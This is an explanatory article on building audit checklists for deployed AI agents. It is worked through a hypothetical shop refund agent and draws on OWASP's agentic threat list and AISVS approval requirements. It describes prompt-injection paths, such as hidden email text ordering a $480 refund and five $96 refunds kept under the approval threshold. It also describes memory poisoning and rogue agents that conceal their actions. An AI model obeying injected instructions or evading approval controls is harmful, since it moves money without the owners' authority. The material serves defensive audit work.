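# Audit checklists for the safety assurance of deployed AI agents

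## What is an audit checklist for an AI agent?

An audit checklist for an AI agent is a list of checkable statements about a system already in use, such as "a person approved every refund above $100 before the money left the company". An auditor inspects the evidence for each statement and records whether the statement holds. The purpose is assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Ready-made collections of such statements include a verification standard from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, and AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents. What an auditor has to check depends on what the agent can do.

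### From chatbot to agent

In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or paying a refund. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes agents similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. NIST limited its questions to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots that aren't set up to act autonomously.

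Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did not choose one and instead set four conditions for the 30 products it catalogued: autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the environment, and generality. An agent that only handles refunds would fail the generality condition, but it fits NIST's description and can still lose money.

A chatbot returns text, which often causes harm only when a person acts on it. An agent can cause harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out. If a chatbot wrongly promises $80 to a customer who is owed nothing, the result is a dispute, but an agent that makes the same mistake has already sent the money, and the company may never get it back. Errors can also persist in an agent's memory, so a false note it saves in March can affect a decision in April. The agent's credentials let it act in the company's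 systems with the company's authority, even though strangers write much of what it reads.

Prompt injection exploits that combination. An attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Some of the literature, including FedScoop's reporting on NIST's experiments, calls this "agent hijacking". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-reading agent to download malware. The guidance also uses an older security term, "confused deputy", for a trusted program that an outsider with few access rights manipulates into using its own greater rights. For example, a customer who cannot open the payments system can write to an agent that has access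 to it.

### The refund agent

As an example, an online shop might use an AI agent, the refund agent, for customer service. The agent's model belongs to an outside supplier, which hosts it and occasionally updates it. The shop wrote the agent's instructions, a few pages of text that include the refund policy. The agent has four tools, for reading email, looking up orders, sending replies and paying refunds. Its memory consists of short notes on each customer's earlier cases.

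The agent's permissions are a read-only account on the order database and a payment credential that nobody else uses. The software around the model should hold any refund above $100 until the human approver, a finance employee, releases it through a separate approval service. The agent and the approval service each write a log, and the payment provider keeps a third, a ledger of the money that actually moved.

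Small design choices in such a system matter a lot. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation's support-ticket agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up instead of checking each request. An attacker who has taken over a third-party scheduling component uses the outdated permissions, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An auditor who asked only whether the support agent had valid authorisation at launch would have missed the flaw.

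The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) starts the post-deployment period when a system is in at least partial working operation. By that definition, the refund agent is deployed even if it answers only one email in twenty. From then on, it deals with real customers, some of them dishonest, and with live orders instead of test records. The agent also changes, for example when the supplier updates the model, an engineer adds a tool, or someone in support rewrites part of the instructions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) emphasises that users adapt too. If customers learn that a certain phrase tends to produce a refund, more of them will use it.

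Even without any of these changes, an agent may take different actions in response to the same request. A good test result from before launch is therefore weak evidence about what the agent did in its third month.

### Three things called a checklist

People who praise or mock checklists often have different kinds in mind. One kind is the operating checklist, which pilots use before take-off and surgical teams use before the first incision. The people using it do the work themselves and already know how, so the list is there to guard against a forgotten step. At the shop, an operating checklist would have the support manager confirm each morning that somebody is on duty to approve refunds and that the threshold is still $100.

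An inspection checklist guides a reviewer who is looking for faults in a document or a piece of code. A typical entry is "Do any two instructions contradict each other?", which an engineer might ask about the refund agent's instructions. The output is a list of defects. If the engineer finds none, the instructions may have no defects or the engineer may have read too fast, and the completed checklist doesn't show which.

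An audit checklist is used to judge whether an agent conforms to a criterion fixed in advance. The auditor is not responsible for the agent and must be able to show someone else the evidence behind each verdict. Evidence that one kind of checklist is useful does not show that another kind is. A trial in which surgical teams skip fewer steps when they use a checklist provides evidence about memory under pressure, but little reason to trust an auditor's verdict on a payment system.

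Many of the agent checklists available to organisations are self-assessments. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) has a readiness list with questions such as "Have you established a trajectory capture system?", meaning a log of the agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and observations. This is a sensible question for a team planning a launch, but the team is assessing itself, and a "yes" doesn't establish which actions are logged or how long the log is kept. The advice under the question, to keep the data for at least as long as the rollout plan runs and index it by task, date and outcome, is closer to what an auditor could use.

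### The anatomy of one audit item

An audit item is one checkable statement on a checklist, together with its scope, the evidence it requires and its pass criterion. The pass criterion is the condition for counting the item as met, and it is fixed before the audit. A finding is what the auditor records when an item is not met or when nobody can show that it is. Here is a possible item for the refund agent, with invented figures.

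| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | A person approved every refund above $100 before payment, for that order, that amount and that receiving account. |
| Scope | The live refund agent under version 3 of the refund policy; all its refunds above $100 from 1 to 31 October 2026. |
| Evidence | The payment provider's ledger; the approval service's log, which the agent cannot alter; the agent's own log. |
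| Pass criterion | Every ledger entry above $100 matches an earlier approval for the same order, amount and account. One unmatched entry fails the item. |
| Finding | Not met. Of 212 refunds above $100, 211 match. For the other, a payment of $480, the agent's log contains a note of approval, but the approval service's log, complete for October, contains none. |

The item requires evidence beyond the agent's log because the stray note could have come from the customer's email ("finance has already approved this").

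This layout is close to the one in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which counts a claim as auditable only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it can't be audited. Zhao's worked example, constructed for teaching, starts from a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March, under version 3 of one policy. This is much narrower than the original statement, and a buyer who reads only that statement will believe the auditor checked more than they did.

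The same example shows why an agent's settings are poor evidence of what it did. The firm's configuration shows that somebody set the agent up with an approval step, but it doesn't record sent emails, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether the claim about March is true. A screenshot of the shop's $100 threshold has the same weakness.

Fixing the pass criterion beforehand prevents disputes in which two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, where the two sides had no agreed criterion. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was discriminatory because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool met another standard of fairness, calibration across groups.

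Some statements, such as that the agent refuses refund instructions hidden in an email, need to be tested and so need a longer specification. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, lists the elements of such a specification as the claim, test method, acceptance criterion, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty.

An auditor also needs a way to record what the available evidence cannot settle. Suppose the approval service had lost two days of its log. Refunds from those days would have no matching approval on file, though a person may well have approved them. Zhao would have the auditor mark these cases as undecidable, name the missing record, and report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype auditing program with a similar category, "not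 externally verifiable", for settings the auditor cannot access. Both situations produce a finding under the definition above. The ISO definition, reproduced in *Audit findings*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), is broader and lets a finding indicate conformity as well as nonconformity.

If every item passes, the completed checklist supports only the claim that these controls were present and working in this configuration at this time. If the supplier replaces the model on 1 November, the October result no longer describes the running system. A pass also doesn't cover anything the item's statement leaves out. For example, the approval item would still pass if an attacker got the refund agent to pay $96 five times. Concluding from a set of passes that the system is "acceptably safe" requires a further argument, which engineers call an assurance case.

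### Neighbouring terms, and how unsettled they are

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from any cause, while security is resistance to people who try to cause harm or gain access they should not have. If the refund agent misreads a long email thread and pays twice, that is a safety failure without an attacker. If hidden text in an email makes the agent send a refund to a thief's card, that is a security failure that also causes harm. Official documents differ on the boundary between the two. NIST, for example, counts it as a security risk when a model that nobody has compromised still threatens the confidentiality, availability or integrity of a system.

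ERA's *Audit* reproduces ISO's definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. An evaluation measures how a system performs on tasks or attacks that a tester chooses, often before release. Monitoring gathers measurements while the system runs, usually for the operator. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, normally based on an audit.

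General auditing has a mature vocabulary, and the main changes in the fourth edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) concerned remote auditing. The vocabulary for AI is less settled. For AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. They concluded that best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring deployed AI were still "nascent". One attendee asked how monitoring differs from an audit, which Rao and colleagues don't answer. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, which could include much of what an auditor does.

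Other complaints in the report relate directly to the parts of an audit item. Attendees were unsure what to measure, asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and wanted thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. Without such thresholds, an audit item has no pass criterion. According to one of the papers, each database of AI incidents has its own criteria. According to another, the term "AI system" has different meanings in ISO standards and the EU's AI Act.

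AI 800-4 records expert opinion, and its literature search ended in June 2025. Drafting has moved quickly since then. Zhao reviewed drafts current in September 2026 on documentation, evaluation and agent authorisation, and found that they describe what a system should record or enable but do not identify which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

An outsider trying to complete a checklist from public documents would often have to write "none found". Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries in their index, and they found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 products. They wrote "none found" where they had found nothing and used "none" only for confirmed absence.

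## How does a threat category become an audit item?

A threat category, such as "tool misuse", is a named class of ways someone can attack an agent or the agent can cause harm. An auditor can't mark "tool misuse" as met or not met, so somebody has to turn it into a statement about the particular agent. That takes six steps: name the threat, trace the path it would take through the agent, find a control that breaks the path, phrase the control as a checkable statement, set how deeply to check it, and record which threats the item covers. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, limit or detect a threat.

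*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and argues that almost all of them list risks without showing how to turn them into tests of a real system. All three authors work for Eticas, an AI auditing firm, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. But OWASP makes the same distinction between its own publications. It presents its top-ten lists as raising awareness and its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) as supplying the detailed controls.

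### Ten named threats

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the ten names. The descriptions below summarize OWASP's post, TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do. |
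| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, because of an ambiguous or poisoned input or too much access. |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks credentials and access it has inherited. |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Somebody has tampered with a tool, prompt or other component the agent relies on. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run. |
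| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory or in material it retrieves. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages between agents misdirect them. |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more damage at each one. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. |
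| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on aims of its own. |

OWASP ties several of the categories to real incidents. For ASI10, it cites a "meltdown" of an agent at the software company Replit. The list is a reasonable place to start, but the categories overlap. If hidden text in an email makes the refund agent pay a thief, the attack is goal hijack when the text redirects the agent and tool misuse when the agent sends the money. Palo Alto Networks defines both categories by much the same damage, including leaked data and hijacked workflows. Someone who writes one item for each category will therefore check some controls twice and may still miss a way the shop could lose money.

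### From a category to a path

A path is the sequence of events by which a threat would cause harm in one particular agent. In a goal hijack at the shop, for example, a customer who bought a $40 lamp might email to complain that it arrived broken. Below the complaint, the customer has written, in white text on a white background, that finance has already approved a $480 refund to a new card. The email tool copies the whole message into the model's input. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction and calls the refund tool with that amount and card. The payment provider issues the refund because the request carries a valid credential.

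*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, proposes four labels for describing any such threat: the parts of the system it affects, the boundary through which it enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent in which researchers have tried it. The lamp email enters at the boundary between outside mail and the model's input. It affects the model's reasoning and then the refund tool, and it violates the rule that only authorised payments leave the shop. The labels are useful because an attack often enters in one place and does its harm in another, which a single category name doesn't show. However, they don't record the order of events, and an auditor needs that order to find where a control could interrupt the attack.

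There are at least four such places in the lamp email example. The shop could strip hidden text from incoming mail. It could tell the model to ignore instructions that arrive by email. It could program the refund tool to pay only the card the customer used, and never more than the order was worth. Or it could hold the refund until a person has reviewed it.

Stripping text and instructing the model both depend on recognising an attack, and attackers can reword. The limits on the refund tool and the human check apply whatever the model outputs. An April 2026 draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, makes this preference general by requiring ordinary program code or a policy engine to make every access decision. A model's statement that the user is allowed to do something must not override that decision. The stray approval note in the refund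 agent's October log is one such statement.

The limit on card and amount would stop the lamp email without human help, but it would not stop a false damage claim on a real $480 order if the refund went to the card used for the purchase. The shop needs the human approver for that claim, and the rest of the derivation follows that control.

### A catalogue of ready-made statements

AISVS is the most direct source of wording for audit items. OWASP describes version 1.0 as a catalogue of testable requirements. It contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which range from training data to monitoring, and chapter 9 covers agents. Requirements begin with "Verify that", so the drafter must complete the sentence with a statement that is either true or false. For instance, requirement C9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule."

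A research wiki accompanies the standard. For each requirement, it lists the threats the control defends against, how to verify the control (audit steps, tools and evidence to collect), and gaps such as immature tools or open research questions. An auditor can therefore trace an unfamiliar requirement back to the attack behind it and judge whether that attack is possible in the agent being audited. If the refund agent can't run code, the auditor can drop the requirements that exist only to contain code execution.

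AISVS excludes risk assessment and governance by design, so the shop has to decide for itself which of its actions are dangerous enough to need approval.

*OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's article for the assurance company LRQA, lists human approval for high-impact actions, spending limits, tool isolation and kill switches among the contents of the released standard's chapter on agents. The detailed approval wording discussed below comes from the April draft, whose requirement numbers don't carry over reliably to the release. For example, 9.4.3 covers logs that reveal tampering in the draft but credential rotation in version 1.0. The draft also refers to chapters 13 and 14, which the released standard doesn't have.

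An audit report that cites only "9.4.3" could therefore mean either of two unrelated controls. Under the AISVS release policy, citations should include the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. The policy also has a good test for when an edit creates a new requirement. A change is editorial if an auditor would still request and accept the same evidence, and any larger change has to wait for a numbered release. Citations of threat lists need versions too, since the lists also change quickly. In September 2026, nine months after the agentic top ten appeared, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new top ten for language-model applications and a separate Agent Control Standard.

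### The approval requirements, one failure at a time

The April draft has six requirements on approval. Five concern the approval itself, and each addresses a weakness that the others do not.

Suppose the shop's only safeguard is a line in the agent's instructions: "Ask finance before refunding more than $100." The model usually obeys, but if the lamp email leads it to conclude that finance has already agreed, it issues the refund without asking. Requirement 9.2.1 of the draft therefore calls for a blocking gate. The software that runs the agent must block the action until it has received and verified a person's explicit approval. Here, the refund tool's code must refuse to pay without that approval, whatever the model has concluded.

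The wording lists financial transfers and external notifications as examples of actions to block, with no minimum amount. An auditor who read it literally would fail the shop for refunding $12 automatically, and perhaps for every reply the agent sends. According to the scope note in the April draft, a separate requirement on organisational policy covers which decisions count as high-risk. The $100 threshold therefore belongs in a written policy that the item cites.

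**Complete display (9.2.2).** With the gate in place, the request reaches the finance employee. The screen shows a summary that the agent wrote, "Refund for damaged goods, order 7731, customer very upset", and only the first four digits of the receiving account. The employee approves the payment without seeing where the money would go. The draft requires the request to show every parameter of the action in full and in one standard form, so that $480 can't appear as "480.00 (see note)" in one request and as "four hundred eighty" in the next. This partly addresses ASI09, the persuasive explanation, because the approver is shown the true figures but may still not read them.

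**Binding to exact parameters (9.2.3).** An employee sees a refund of $148 to the customer's own card and approves it. Before the payment, the agent reads another email in the thread and calls the refund tool with $480 and a different card. If the approval service recorded only "case 7731: approved", the tool finds an approval for the case and pays the $480.

Cryptography closes this hole. The approval service and the refund tool share a secret key that the model never sees. When the employee approves, the service computes a short code from the key and the approved details:

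*code = MAC(key; order, amount, account, requester, case)*

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a code computed from the input and a secret key. Changing any input changes the code unpredictably, and nobody can compute it without the key. Before paying, the refund tool computes the code again from the refund it is about to make. If the amount has changed from $148 to $480, the new code doesn't match the original and the tool refuses the payment. The draft also accepts a digital signature, which provides the same check without a shared key.

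Ordinary access control uses logins and permissions to establish that an agent may make refunds, but it provides no evidence that an approver signed a particular refund. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a work-in-progress proposal for an internet standard, makes this distinction.

**Single use (9.2.4).** The employee approves $480 and the agent calls the refund tool, but the connection times out before the agent receives confirmation, so it tries again. Both payments go through. The binding doesn't prevent this, because the order, amount and account are identical both times. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who could trigger a retry could exploit it. Under the draft, each approval carries a nonce, a number that occurs only once. The tool keeps a list of the nonces it has accepted and refuses any already on it.

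**Expiry (9.2.5).** On Monday the employee approves a refund for a missing parcel, but the payment system is down and the approval goes unused. On Wednesday the parcel turns up. On Friday the agent works through its backlog, finds that the unused approval is still valid and matches the refund amount, and pays. A maximum lifetime for approvals prevents this if the tool rejects expired ones.

The nonce and the expiry time should go into the code along with the other details. The draft treats them as separate requirements and doesn't state this, but if the agent could edit the expiry time, it could keep the approval from expiring.

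Under the sixth requirement (9.2.6), if the shop can reverse an action, it must define and test how to do so. For example, it might cancel a refund that the provider has not yet settled.

These failures show that the October audit item's pass criterion was too weak, because it required only a matching earlier approval. Two $480 payments made on one approval would both pass, as would an October payment made on an August approval. The criterion should also require that each approval match only one payment and that the payment follow within a stated time. Even then, the item would not show what the employee saw on the screen.

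### Splitting compound requirements

A compound requirement contains several conditions, and an operator may meet only some of them. Requirement 9.4.4 in the April draft has four: an agent's credentials rotate on a schedule, they rotate when there are signs of compromise, the operator can revoke them rapidly, and the operator can quarantine an agent it suspects. Suppose the shop changes its payment credential every 90 days but would need two days to cancel a stolen one. "Met" would be false, and "partly met" would be open to negotiation. "Not met" would be true, but it wouldn't tell the engineers which part to repair, and a shop that had never changed a credential would get the same result.

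The requirement on scheduled rotation in version 1.0 has one condition. Display and binding went through a similar change. They began as a single requirement, and the drafters later separated them. Splitting a requirement can cause a condition to be lost during editing, so whoever splits it should be able to show where each part went.

HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme for information security, gets a similar result without rewriting anything. In a draft requirement on AI systems, it tells assessors to examine policies for each "evaluative element" in the requirement statement.

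Applied to the refund agent, the five requirements on the approval itself become eight items. The figure of 30 minutes is invented.

| Item | Verify that … | Draft source | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the refund tool pays nothing above $100 until it receives an approval | 9.2.1 | 1 |
| 2 | the refund tool rejects any approval that did not come from the approval service | 9.2.1 | 1 |
| 3 | the approver's screen shows the order, the full amount and the full receiving account | 9.2.2 | 2 |
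| 4 | the refund tool refuses to pay if the order, amount or account differs from the approved one | 9.2.3 | 2 |
| 5 | the refund tool refuses an approval that a different agent requested | 9.2.3 | 2 |
| 6 | the refund tool refuses an approval from a different case | 9.2.3 | 2 |
| 7 | the refund tool refuses an approval it has already used | 9.2.4 | 2 |
| 8 | the refund tool refuses an approval more than 30 minutes old | 9.2.5 | 2 |

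Item 4 still names three details. They could become three items, but the same few lines of code compare all of them, and an auditor can test them in one sitting and note which comparison failed. Splitting pays off where the parts can fail separately and need different evidence or different repairs. Beyond that point it only lengthens the list. (What evidence would settle each item is a separate matter.)

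The shop had to supply the number in item 8 because the draft asks only for "a defined maximum" lifetime, just as the released requirement on credentials asks for "a defined schedule". A credential that changes once every ten years is on a defined schedule. Such wording lets one standard serve very different organisations, but until somebody fills in the figure, the requirement is easy to pass and passing it proves little.

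### Setting the depth

AISVS has three levels of depth. OWASP intends Level 1 for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that face customers, handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for settings such as critical infrastructure, where sophisticated attacks are likely. It advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. The refund agent deals with customers and moves money, so Level 2 is the natural target.

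In the April draft, only the blocking gate is at Level 1. Display, binding, single use and expiry are at Level 2, so a shop could pass every Level 1 approval requirement with an agent that obtains approval for $148 and pays $480. A buyer who hears that an agent "has human approval" should ask which level the auditor used.

A level determines which items go on the list, but not how hard the auditor should try to make each one fail. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a worked example on leaks of personal data, using published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers placed an email address in the model's context and then tried to extract it. When they showed the model no examples of a model disclosing such data, it disclosed the address in 0% of trials. The rate was 51% after one example and 84% after three.

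The model would have passed an item that read "Verify that the agent does not disclose customers' email addresses" under the weakest test and failed it badly under the other two, so the item has to specify how strong the attack is. The average of the three rates, 45%, doesn't describe any of the three situations, which is why Eticas doesn't use averages. It converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, here 1, 4 and 5, and the worst severity determines the grade, from A to E. The model got an E. A second label records whether the problem is isolated or systemic. Here it was systemic, because two of the three checks had a severity of 3 or above.

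The thresholds differ according to how the data gets out. Severity 5 begins at a 60% leak rate when the user had put the data into the conversation, but at 30% when the model reproduces it from its training data, because in that case the person affected didn't know about the exposure. The distinction is sensible, but the exact figures are a judgment. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call them a first calibration, and they disclose thresholds in full only for this example, so outsiders can't check how Eticas grades other risks. The example is evidence that an auditor can turn a named risk into a grade, but it rests on an old model and a public benchmark, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents leak.

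Ranking within a level is useful when the shop has six failed items and one engineer. OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents, is meant for such decisions. It combines a conventional severity score with features of the agent, such as its autonomy and use of tools. A flaw in how an agent reads email would matter more in the refund agent, which holds a payment credential, than in an agent that only drafts replies for a person to send. The shop can use these scores to order repairs, but it shouldn't use them to decide whether an item passes, because a low score on one item doesn't offset a high score on another.

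### Recording coverage

The last step is to record which threats each item covers. A table with paths as rows and items as columns is enough. The table below groups the eight approval items under five headings and adds a sixth heading, "credential". This heading covers an item that someone at the shop derived separately from ASI03: "Verify that the agent's payment credential cannot pay more than $100 without approval." A mark means the control directly interrupts the path.

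| Path through the refund agent | Category | Gate (1–2) | Display (3) | Binding (4–6) | Single use (7) | Expiry (8) | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email requests a $480 refund | ASI01 | ● | | | | | ● |
| The agent misreads a thread and requests $300 that nobody is owed | ASI02 | ● | | | | | ● |
| A polished summary distracts the approver from a changed account | ASI09 | | ● | | | | |
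| The amount changes after approval | ASI02 | | | ● | | | |
| A timeout makes the agent pay twice | none | | | | ● | | |
| The agent uses an old approval after the parcel has turned up | none | | | | | ● | |
| One customer obtains five refunds of $96 by hidden instructions | ASI01 | | | | | | |
| A false note in memory leads to small refunds | ASI06 | | | | | | |
| The supplier updates the model and it grants refunds more freely | none | | | | | | |

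Two identical columns suggest a duplicate. Here "gate" and "credential" interrupt the same two paths. Before deleting one, the auditor should find out whether a single fault could defeat both. If both items describe the same check inside the refund tool, the second only makes the list look stronger than it is. If the payment provider enforces the $100 limit on its own systems, the shop has two independent barriers, and both items should stay.

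Empty rows are gaps, such as the five refunds of $96 that stay under the threshold. The April draft requires the agent to stop when a running total of its spending passes a limit, but it keeps a separate total for each chain of requests, and five emails would probably start five chains. The shop needs a total for each customer, so a better item would be "Verify that the refund tool requires approval once a customer's refunds in any seven days exceed $100." An attacker with five customer accounts could get around that, which adds another row. For the remaining two gaps, the shop could draw items from the AISVS chapters on memory, model change control and the model supply chain.

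Starting from a list of controls would not have revealed any of this. AISVS has an inventory that sorts controls by type and gives the requirement numbers for each. For example, a pre-release copy in a Japanese edition, *付録 D* ("Appendix D"), lists the unique identity of each agent under authentication and refers to requirement 9.4.1. Such an inventory helps auditors find duplicates, but it can't show gaps, because a threat without a written control has no entry.

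Duplicates also arise between standards. If the shop's customers ask for conformity with three frameworks, it could end up proving one control three times. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a joint effort called MOSAIC, to which the OWASP AI Exchange has contributed a shared taxonomy linking terms and controls across the participating standards. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map their own categories to 18 outside frameworks and grade how closely they match. Leakage of personal data matches one control in the certification standard AIUC-1 exactly, but has only a "narrow" match with the EU AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks. The researchers describe one mapping as serving seven frameworks at once. The frameworks do share the concept, but an auditor should be wary of reusing a result where the match is narrow, because the legal provision and the tested risk differ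 in scope.

### Starting from the workflow

Three of the nine paths in the table have no OWASP category. These include a double payment caused by a timeout, which involves no attacker, and an ordinary supplier update, which involves no compromised component. A person reading down a list of threats would be unlikely to think of either.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's addendum on securing agentic AI starts from the agent's workflow instead. The refund agent reads the email, looks up the order, decides, requests approval if necessary, pays, writes a note and replies. At each step, the auditor asks what the agent receives, what it can change, and what happens if the step fails, repeats or comes late. The auditor finds the double payment by asking what happens if the payment step runs twice, and the stale approval by asking how long the agent can wait between approval and payment.

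This route can miss whatever the diagram leaves out. If the engineers forgot that an outside scheduling component starts the agent each morning, no step in the diagram will lead the auditor to ask about it, whereas "supply chain" on a list of threats might. People also tend to draw a system they built as they intended it to work. For an agent as small as this one, working from both the diagram and the threat list takes perhaps an extra afternoon, and the coverage table can hold both sets of results. For a large system, it is probably better to start with the workflow, which gives the auditor real paths to attach the threat categories to, and then use the categories to find what the diagram left out.

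### Threats that resist translation

The method requires a path and a place to cut it, and ASI10, the rogue agent, often has neither. If an agent conceals its actions or pursues aims of its own, the trouble starts inside the model, with no hostile email or forged message for a control to catch. "Verify that the agent has no harmful aims" is worded like an audit item, but nobody knows what evidence would settle it. In practice, drafters instead write items that limit the damage. The April draft requires that operators of a group of agents can halt them all, and prevent new ones from starting, within a response time fixed in advance. An auditor can check that by timing a shutdown. The item is worthwhile, but it applies only after somebody has noticed a problem.

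Detection is harder to specify. The draft also requires monitoring that detects unsafe emergent behaviour, such as "abnormal call graphs" (unusual patterns in which agents call one another). Before an auditor could use this requirement, someone would have to define a normal call pattern, and that definition would need revising whenever the agents' work changed.

Interaction between agents poses a different problem because the path to harm can run through several systems with separate owners. Suppose the refund agent marks a broken lamp as returned, and a warehouse stock agent treats returned lamps as fit to sell. Each agent follows its instructions and could pass its own checklist. The next customer receives the broken lamp and asks for a refund, and the cycle repeats. An audit item for this failure would have to cover what "returned" means in both systems, but each owner's auditor may lack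 the authority to examine both.

There is also less research to draw on for these threats. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials, along with 11 benchmarks, most of them tied to the same studies. The attacks concentrated on the model's prompts and reasoning, its memory and its tools, mainly in single agents. Threats that involve complex groups of agents, unfold over a long time, or work through the relationship between agent and human received less attention. The survey covers only work with public materials, so other research may exist. Still, an auditor who wants a tested attack to run against the refund agent will find many like the lamp email and far fewer that try to persuade the approver. This gap is a concern because all the approval items rely on the approver's judgment.

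The law provides few criteria for auditing agents either. Galdon Clavell and colleagues made agentic AI one of the ten top-level categories in their taxonomy, and when they mapped it to other frameworks, they found that the major regulations were written before AI was deployed as agents. An auditor can often take the pass criterion for a privacy item from an existing rule, but will mostly have to agree on one with the shop for an item on an agent's autonomy.

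When a threat can't be turned into an audit item, the worst response is to drop it from the table, because readers of the finished audit will assume that someone considered it and found it covered. Eticas keeps such threats in its taxonomy, which lists three ways personal data can leak: from the conversation, from the training data, and from one customer's records into another customer's session. The firm has tests for the first two but none yet for the third, which its entry shows as an empty slot. Leaks between customers are probably the biggest concern for the refund agent, because it keeps notes on every customer's earlier cases.

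## What evidence does each item require?

The evidence an audit item requires depends on the kind of claim being checked. An auditor can check the claim "The refund tool refuses an approval it has already used" in a minute by presenting the same approval twice, because it describes how a program behaves. No test in November can establish that "A person approved every refund above $100 in October", because that claim is about a month of past events. The auditor also has to recognise evidence that only looks convincing.

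### Examine, interview, test

Much of the vocabulary comes from NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), the assessment guide to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems. Under the guide, assessors can examine something, such as a policy, configuration file or log; interview the people who run or use a control; or test the control by operating it under set conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones. They apply these methods to four kinds of object: specifications (documents such as policies and designs), mechanisms (safeguards in hardware or software), activities (things people do, such as making backups) and individuals. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)*, an assessment procedure is a set of objectives, each with the methods and objects that assessors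 could use to check whether it is met.

AC-5, the NIST control on separation of duties, is an example for the refund agent. As reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it wants to keep separate, and to define access rights that support the separation. The organisation chooses the duties, so the shop might list requesting a refund, approving it, and administering the approval service. The auditor then has two objectives, one about the document and one about the access rights.

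The auditor reads the refund policy document and finds all the duties in it. The auditor then checks access rights in the approval service's list of accounts, where an engineer who administers the service also appears as an approver. In interviews, the auditor learns that the engineer received the extra right in launch week and nobody removed it. The auditor also learns that the finance employee lends a colleague the approver's login during holidays, which no file records. Finally, the auditor tests a copy of the service and finds that it rejects a refund approval made with the agent's credential but accepts one from the engineer.

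The engineer's extra right means that the shop fails the objective on access rights. The shared login doesn't clearly fail AC-5, which only requires the shop to identify and document the duties that need separating and define access rights to support that separation. A shop can do all of that while colleagues share passwords. The shared login matters more under AU-10, also on STIGViewer, which requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed an action such as an approval. The approval service's log records an account, so if two people use that account, the log doesn't show which of them approved.

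In *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST says control assessments should determine how far a control works as intended and produces the desired outcome. They are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results", or about paperwork to get through an audit. This is a fair objection to a checklist of documents, but it is weaker against an item whose pass criterion concerns the outcome, such as one that passes only if nobody able to alter the approval service approved a refund in October.

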